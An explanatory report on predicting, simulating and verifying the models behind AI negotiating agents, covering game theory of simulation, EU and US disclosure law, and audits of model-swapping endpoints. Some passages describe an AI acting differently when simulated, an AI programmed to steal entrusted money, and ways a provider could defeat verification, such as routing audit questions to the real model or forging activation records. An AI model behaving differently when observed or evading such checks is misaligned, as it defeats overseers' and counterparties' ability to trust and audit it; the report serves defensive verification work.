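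A record of past behaviour was more useful. Given the target's measured history, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, made predictions that correlated with the target's behaviour at 0.28. The target's own predictions from the same record correlated less well, at 0.19. A buyer with transcripts of earlier deals could therefore use any capable model to forecast the seller's next move, without knowing which model the seller uses.

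### When a similar model is good enough

The last two rows of the table suggest that testing in the real situation can matter more for predicting a model's behaviour than testing the model itself. Running the target model on invented scenarios predicted its behaviour less well than measuring other models in the real ones. But in one test, which examined whether agents turn against their users' interests, invented scenarios did better, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.30.

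A high correlation is also not enough to set a price. Suppose the seller's agent accepts three offers 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, while a similar model accepts them 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The correlation is perfect, but a buyer that relied on the similar model would overestimate each acceptance rate by 30 percentage points.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model:

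model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is 56%. In tests of which school and university subjects models found hard, the share was only about 4%, because the models mostly struggled with the same ones. It reached about 97% in tests of agents that had to follow a company's policy while using tools. Negotiation over several turns is probably more like the policy tests, where the average of other models poorly predicts what a given model will do.

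The accuracy formula shows when these similarities help. It can also be written as:

predictive accuracy = b + q × (a − b)

Suppose a buyer can predict the counterparty's choices with 70% accuracy if it has identified the right model, but has only a 50% chance of having done so. If the wrong model is a close relative that gives 68% accuracy, the overall accuracy is 69%, almost as good as with a certain identification. If the wrong model is unrelated and gives 50% accuracy, the overall accuracy falls to 60%. Yan and colleagues' test sometimes misidentified Grok 4.5 as Grok 4.6, but that error may do little harm if the two models bargain alike.

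Related models bargain alike in some families but not in others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested models bargaining against copies of themselves. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains, as a range across each provider's weaker and stronger models.

| Provider | Average buyer's share | Range across its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38% to 42% |
| Google | 50% | 44% to 54% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53% to 91% |

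Knowing the family was enough to predict the average split closely for OpenAI's models, but a buyer who knew only that a model was from the Qwen family might expect anything from a roughly even split to nearly all the gains. These are averages under known instructions, so they don't show how well one model predicts another's individual offers.

The result also depends on the opponent. When the strongest models from different providers bargained with each other, swapping which provider's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A buyer should therefore run its own agent against the copy, because letting the copy play both sides may show only how the model bargains with itself.

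### One deal and many deals

An average is easier to predict than a single choice because chance events tend to cancel out. Suppose the copy correctly shows that the seller's agent accepts an offer 70% of the time. A buyer who predicts acceptance every time will still be wrong in about 30% of deals. But over 100 independent deals, the acceptance rate will usually be between 61% and 79%, and over 10,000 it will usually be within one point of 70%.

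Tests on other tasks show the same pattern. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 requirements. In *MemCode* (2026), a memory system for agents used GPT-4o-mini to answer 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero. The best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers. More than 13 answers may have changed between those runs, since a newly right answer cancels out a newly wrong one in the total.

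A buyer with many deals to make doesn't need to predict each reply. It only needs to know which offer earns most on average. Suppose the buyer values the part at 63 dollars, and a refused offer ends the talks:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Profit if accepted | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46 | 60% | $17 | $10.20 |
| $51 | 90% | $12 | $10.80 |

The offer of 51 is only slightly better. If the true acceptance rates were 65% and 85%, the offer of 46 would be better. Twenty rehearsals of each offer would be too few to tell which is better, because the estimated 60% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The buyer would need roughly 900 rehearsals of each offer for the 60-cent difference to be twice its standard error. Running that many may not be worthwhile, since choosing the worse of two such similar offers costs little.

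More deals don't correct an error in the copy, though. If the copy's minimum price is five dollars too high, the buyer will overestimate the seller's minimum every time. A regular buyer can notice the mistake from the results of past offers, which a buyer making a single deal doesn't have. If the copy predicts 70% acceptance and the real agent accepts only 20 of 50 offers, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the buyer should change its copy.

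### When the seller expects a simulation

The discussion so far has assumed that the seller's agent is fixed, but a deployer who knows that buyers can simulate its agent may design it differently. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how this changes the outcome.

The main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If she does and the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the AI steals the money, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she declines, neither gains anything. When Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects it to steal, so she declines.

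Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out exactly what it will do. She then trusts it only if it will cooperate. She can't simply skip the simulation and always trust the AI, because the company would then program it to steal. If the company programs theft with probability d, Alice's average results, in thousands of dollars, are:

trust without checking = 25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d

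simulate first = 25 × (1 − d) − 7

Alice does equally well by simulating the AI or trusting it blindly when d, the probability that it steals, is 7%. This is how often the AI steals in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, which makes theft and cooperation equally profitable for the company. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked out.

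The avoided losses are worth $7,000 on average, exactly what the simulation costs. The average benefit equals the cost in any equilibrium where the simulator simulates only some of the time. If the price fell to $3,000, the company would program theft only 3% of the time, and Alice wouldn't simulate more often. Cheaper simulation therefore helps her by making theft less frequent.

Simulation has different effects in other games:

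- **Both sides gain** when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation is cheap enough.
- **Only the simulator can gain** when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Haggling over the price of a sale that both sides are certain to make is close to this case.
- **Only the simulated side gains** in some games where it can commit itself first. In one example, free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1, while the other side's rises from 1 to 2.
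- **Both sides lose** when cooperation requires a secret. In another example, two partners would each gain 100 from a joint business, but one could use simulation to learn the other's password and steal the profits. The other partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

The third case could easily arise in bargaining. A seller who expects buyers to rehearse can instruct its agent never to accept less than $55. The buyer finds out in rehearsal that no argument lowers the price, and its best response may be to pay $55. Without the rehearsal, the buyer might have held out and the seller might have given in. A buyer can therefore be worse off because the seller knows the buyer can simulate the negotiation.

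These results assume that simulation reveals the AI's exact action, including any random choice. A buyer with a copy of a language model normally learns only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this difference matters in a similar trust game, where cooperation earns each side $20,000 and theft moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob, who runs the AI.

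Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust the AI if it cooperates at least 83.3% (100/120) of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to make it cooperate more often than that. But at 83.3%, trusting the AI earns Alice nothing on average, so she doesn't recover the cost of the simulation. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulation she walks out again.

Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that simulation that reveals only the odds doesn't help in any game where the simulated agent sees the other side's move before acting. Much of bargaining has this form, since the seller's agent sees an offer before responding. However, the result assumes that both sides choose their best strategies, so it doesn't protect a seller who deploys an ordinary agent without expecting anyone to practise against it.

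Simulation can help again if Alice has a cautious option, such as keeping the money somewhere harder to steal from, and the AI can't tell which option she chose. Suppose the cautious option earns each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and limits her loss to $25,000 if it steals. Bob now wants Alice to trust the AI fully, because he earns more that way. She will prefer full trust only if the AI cooperates about 88% of the time. At that rate, full trust earns her almost $5,900 on average, enough to cover a simulation that costs $2,000.

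Both papers also assume that the AI can't behave differently when someone simulates it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this to become harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable. They also warn that the other side might supply false source code or change its agent after the simulation.

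## Disclosing the underlying model and checking the disclosure

A buyer wouldn't have to infer the seller's model if the seller had to name it and the buyer could check the answer. Current law requires neither the disclosure nor a way to check it. It mostly requires AI systems to disclose that they are AI, and the available checks work much better for a provider's customer than for someone negotiating with an agent.

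### Being an AI, being responsible and naming the model

A disclosure rule can require a deployer to reveal that its agent is an AI, who is responsible for it, or which model it runs on. The first disclosure tells the buyer that no human is reading the buyer's messages. The name of the responsible company gives the buyer someone to complain to or sue. But the buyer can rehearse against the model only if it knows the model's name.

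Duties to identify the responsible business are much older than AI agents. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online businesses to give their name, address and contact details, whether a person or a machine answers messages. Duties to disclose that a system is an AI are newer and becoming more common.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require providers to name the model. A seller that builds an agent on another company's model would probably count as a provider, because the term covers whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page includes the amendments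 of July 2026, which changed only the paragraph on codes of practice.

Even the duty to disclose that one is an AI does not apply between two agents. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, the duty covers only direct, two-way exchanges with natural persons, not communication between machines. The seller's agent in the earlier example need not disclose that it is an AI if the buyer sends its own agent, but it must if one of the buyer's employees writes the messages, because the rule protects professionals as well as consumers.

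An agent often can't know in advance whom it will meet. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, under the draft guidelines on Article 50, an agent must identify itself as an AI to third parties as well as to its own user whenever the provider can't reliably rule out contact with people. The final guidelines also contain wording on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations are ready.

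Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The mark must show that an AI produced the content but need not identify which one. Messages that only machines read are exempt. Fines for violating Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to the companies that build systems on them. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policies and its release date. The seller may therefore receive a good deal of documentation about its model, but Article 53 does not require it to pass any of this to a buyer. *Article 53* also exempts many models released under free and open-source licences from the developers' duty to inform.

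The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act don't appear to have added a duty to name the underlying model. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises them as delaying enforcement of some obligations, easing requirements for some businesses and prohibiting additional practices.

### What US states require

State laws on bots also concern whether the other party is human. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A deployer can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose that use when a consumer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires notice when a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human.

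California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models it covers to publish safety information, but it doesn't require a shop to tell its customers which model answers them.

None of these EU or state provisions requires an agent to name its model to the other party in a transaction. Other laws might, since Article 50 leaves other transparency duties in place and some industries have their own rules. A contract can also require disclosure. A deployer that chooses to name a model risks legal liability if it lies, because general rules against deceptive business practices, such as the US Federal Trade Commission Act, cover false claims about a product.

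### What protocols and licences reveal

Agents increasingly connect through shared protocols, which could carry a model's name even where no law requires disclosure. The versions published in 2025 mostly describe the agent's owner, abilities and permissions.

| Scheme | What the other side receives | The model's name |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents | An "agent card" with the agent's name, provider, version, skills and login methods | No standard field |
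| MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools | The name and version of the client software | Only if the tool's server asks the client's model to write something |
| AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents | Signed proof of what the user authorised | Not required |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature that shows which registered agent is visiting | Not required |

The version on an A2A card refers to the agent and can stay the same when the deployer changes the model. The client information in MCP usually identifies the harness rather than the model. However, MCP has a feature called sampling, in which a server sends a request for the client's model to answer, and the standard reply includes a field for the model's name. The client fills in this field, and the protocol doesn't check it.

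A compulsory field would probably produce many honest answers, as it did in *Say Shibboleth*, but only while deployers had no reason to put a false name in the system prompt.

Some model licences require products to credit the model. Meta's licences for recent Llama models require companies that offer a product containing Llama to display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 requires a product to display the model's name in its interface only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require notices when someone distributes the software, but generally not when they only run it as a service.

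These terms are of limited help to a buyer. The "Built with Llama" notice doesn't give the model's version and may appear on a page that the buyer's agent never opens. The licensee promises Meta that it will display the notice, and the buyer normally can't enforce that promise.

### The case for and against a naming duty

Xi argues that customers need to know a model's identity because the model and its provider affect how long a service keeps data and who else handles it. A buyer who shares confidential drawings with a seller's agent has the same interest in where the messages go. The argument also covers unequal information, since the seller knows which model it chose and can test its weaknesses, while the buyer has to guess.

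*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is mainly concerned with accountability. It points out that after an AI system causes harm, an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut it down. The paper proposes giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that people dealing with the instance could use to look up information about it. Chan and colleagues consider such identifiers most useful where a system can have large effects, such as in financial transactions.

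An identifier of this kind could include the model's name, but much of its value doesn't depend on that, because a buyer with a claim first needs to find the deployer. The model's name matters for liability if the deployer blames a defect in the model.

Against a naming duty, the strongest objection is that it would help attackers. Websites that target particular models, like those Lugoloobi and colleagues describe, would no longer have to identify them first. Deployers can also argue that their choice of model is a trade secret. The AI Act gives this argument some support by treating the documentation that Article 53 produces, trade secrets included, as confidential. (The provision is in the copy of Article 53 published by Mishcon de Reya.)

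Requiring parties to name their models could also make bargaining less equal. A company that buys thousands of parts can afford to test each candidate offer in hundreds of practice negotiations, while someone selling one used car can't. If both must name their models, the company learns how to bargain against the private seller, who gains almost nothing in return.

Game-theoretic work by Kovařík and colleagues suggests that whether agents must name their underlying model should depend on the kind of transaction. Easy simulation can benefit both sides when only a lack of trust prevents a deal, but not when they are just haggling over a price. Requiring agents to name their model is therefore easier to justify when they hold other people's money than when they haggle.

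### Telling only a regulator or an intermediary

A deployer could also disclose its model to someone who doesn't bargain with it. A regulator could keep a register, hidden from attackers, of which model each agent runs on, and warn the affected deployers if it found a dangerous fault in one model. A marketplace could do the same for its sellers. It could also give buyers less specific information, such as whether an agent's model has passed a security test.

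This arrangement moves the problem of trust to the intermediary. A marketplace that also sells its own goods could rehearse against every agent on its register, and a leak would expose all of them at once. The arrangement works better when the intermediary has no stake in the price.

A sealed disclosure requires less trust. The deployer combines the model's exact name with a long random number, calculates a hash (a short code that changes completely if the input changes) and gives the buyer the hash before the talks. If there is a dispute later, the deployer reveals the name and the number, and the buyer checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, the buyer could hash the names of a few hundred known models until one matched. Xi recommends a similar commitment for auditors who want to prove that they identified a model before its developer revealed it.

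A deployer can commit to a hash of a false model name. The hash proves only that the deployer hasn't changed the name since then, so someone must also check the name against the model.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

Equality testing checks whether an endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent both the same 25 prompts, each a short excerpt from Wikipedia for the model to continue. Their test compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates:

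distance = average match within the reference's replies + average match within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the endpoint. If a reply from the reference and a reply from the endpoint also match at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

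Chance alone will produce some distance. To find out how much, the auditor can mix the two sets of replies, split them at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the two distributions are the same.

With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected changes such as lower precision or a hidden watermark with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test used Wikipedia. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected the harder swaps between two Llama models only about 75% of the time.

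*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the auditor runs the claimed model locally and collects about 100 replies to the same prompt. The auditor then scores these replies and the endpoint's by how highly the local model ranks their tokens, and finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100.

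If the endpoint runs the claimed model, every rank is equally likely, so over 200 prompts about 20 replies should fall in the lowest tenth of ranks. If 60 do, the endpoint differs from the claimed model in some way. The test requires access to the reference model's token probabilities, which rules out many closed models.

### Honest providers that fail

Both tests can reject the right model if the provider has added a system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang and colleagues compared each of five small open-weight models without a system prompt to the same model with one of three system prompts. The weights were identical, so every rejection was an error.

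| Test | A single space | "You are a helpful assistant." | Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 67% |
| Rank-based test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53% |
| LLMmap, adapted for verification | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20% |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7% |

Each percentage comes from only 15 cases, with models of under 2 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models. The equality test correctly detected a difference between the two sets of outputs, but the prompts caused it. A difference in outputs doesn't by itself show that the provider has swapped the model.

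AgentProv does better because short prompts rarely changed which tools a model chose. It made one false rejection, of Gemma 3 1B, which called tools differently under the customer-service prompt. A full check takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

Added text is common. Wang and colleagues counted tokens at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% didn't match the model's official format, some because of hidden system prompts. When they tried the three methods on nine endpoints, the equality test accepted one as genuine, the rank-based test accepted two, and AgentProv accepted seven. Nobody outside the providers knows what the nine endpoints were running, so AgentProv's higher figure could mean fewer false alarms, more missed changes, or both.

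### Why audits report such different failure rates

Published audits disagree widely about how often an endpoint fails to match the model it advertises.

| Audit | What it tested | Standard for passing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models | Same distribution as Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24 endpoints of "shadow" APIs | LLMmap confirms the advertised model | 45.83%, or 11 of 24 |
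| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models | Advertised model is the best match among 94 | 4 (4%) |
| Parikh, October 2026 | The same 96 endpoints | Same answers as other hosts of the model | 22 (23%) |

The last two rows use the same answers from the same endpoints, so only the standard accounts for the gap between 4% and 23%. An honest host can fail an equality test, so the 11 Llama endpoints' failures don't prove that their hosts swapped models. Gao and colleagues found that some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been, but a badly configured server can also cause that.

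The savings from swapping models probably explain much of the high rate for shadow APIs, which resell access to leading models outside the developers' official channels. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 but serves a small open model saves far more than a host that swaps one open model for another. Wang and colleagues report that the audit found a shadow API serving GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5.

The 45.83% figure is uncertain. LLMmap makes mistakes when hidden prompts change a model's answers, so some of the 11 endpoints that failed may have been running the model they advertised. The figure also covers only eight models at each of three providers, and three other providers could have given a very different result. The audits don't show that providers in general became more honest between 2024 and 2026, because nobody applied the same test to the same kind of endpoint in both years.

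### Gemma 4 under the name of Llama 4 Maverick

Parikh's audit is cheap enough for an ordinary customer to repeat. He directed requests to one provider at a time and asked each endpoint 96 one-word questions four times, for a total of $7.20. Four endpoints failed. The results for one of them are consistent with Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off, and only one clearly ran a different model.

That endpoint advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B best and placed Maverick 91st of 94 candidates. When asked for its name and maker, it answered Gemma 4 and Google DeepMind in two of three replies, while two other hosts of Maverick answered Llama and Meta every time. Its token counts also matched Gemma 4's, as described earlier. A model's answer about its identity is weak evidence alone, but here it agreed with the answer matching and the token counts, which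 don't depend on it.

Parikh informed the provider and OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from the marketplace.

One bad endpoint among 96 can affect many customers. On the day of the audit, when OpenRouter chose the host, four of ten requests for Maverick returned Gemma 4's token counts. A buyer rehearsing against Maverick that day might have practised against Gemma 4 almost half the time.

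The last two failures remain unexplained. Mistral's own endpoint is advertised as Mistral Small 3.2, but its answers resembled those of a later release in two of three runs. Mistral may be serving the newer model under the old name, or the 12 tokens of hidden text it adds may have changed the answers. The other endpoint is advertised as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its answers were closest to those of Qwen 3.8 27B in one run and Grok 4.5 in the next two, so the closest match clearly doesn't show which model it runs.

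Parikh also checked whether bad endpoints had contaminated his reference profiles, which he had collected without choosing hosts. He built new profiles from hosts that had passed, and the same four endpoints failed. A dishonest provider could still defeat the audit by sending the published questions to the real model and all other requests to a different one. Nobody has tested whether private questions would prevent this in this audit.

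### Repeating the computation

An auditor who has the model's weights can check individual tokens instead of comparing distributions. DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, does this with the provider's random seed. When a model chooses a token, common serving software adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

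The auditor runs the provider's text through its own copy of the model, recreates the random numbers and finds the token with the highest total at each step. Suppose the totals are 5.6 for "blue", 5.5 for "red" and 1.2 for "green". If the provider's text has "red", the gap is only 0.1, which might come from rounding differences between hardware. If it has "green", the gap is 4.4, and many gaps that large mean that the provider used a different model or different settings.

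With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model at 4-bit precision from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Very small changes were harder to detect when the provider and auditor used different graphics cards. With one Qwen3 model, for example, the auditor struggled to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. If the provider won't share its seed, the auditor can ask for answers at temperature 0, where the choice of tokens doesn't depend on random numbers.

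A second version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit precision, but the provider must send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each reply. This record doesn't prove that the advertised model wrote the reply. A provider could have another model write it, run the finished text through the advertised model and send the genuine record from that run.

Neither version suits a buyer in a negotiation. To repeat the computation, the auditor needs everything the model read, including the system prompt, which contains the seller's lowest price. An independent auditor could do the check under a duty of confidentiality, but the seller can't safely give the buyer the same material.

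Zero-knowledge proofs would solve this problem in principle, because they prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for one token from Llama 2 7B. At that speed, proving a 50-token offer would take about a day and a half.

### Attestation by hardware

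In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that software-only checks are unreliable and propose trusted execution environments instead. As Bruckner notes, they showed that simple comparisons of outputs fail because outputs vary even when a provider runs the model it claims to run.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. When it loads a program and a model, it calculates a hash of both and signs the hash with a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model. If the hashes match, the customer knows what the machine has loaded without seeing the system prompt.

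For a negotiating agent, the signature also has to cover each message. Otherwise the seller could keep the advertised model running in the protected environment and have another model write the offers. Similarly, the harness can change a price after the model has produced it, unless the harness runs inside the protected environment too. The buyer must also trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has physically tampered with the machine.

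Attestation works best for an unmodified public model, whose hash anyone can calculate. A private fine-tune's hash matches nothing the buyer can look up. The seller can still prove that the weights haven't changed since last month, which a returning buyer may find useful, but a hash alone can't show which public model those weights came from.
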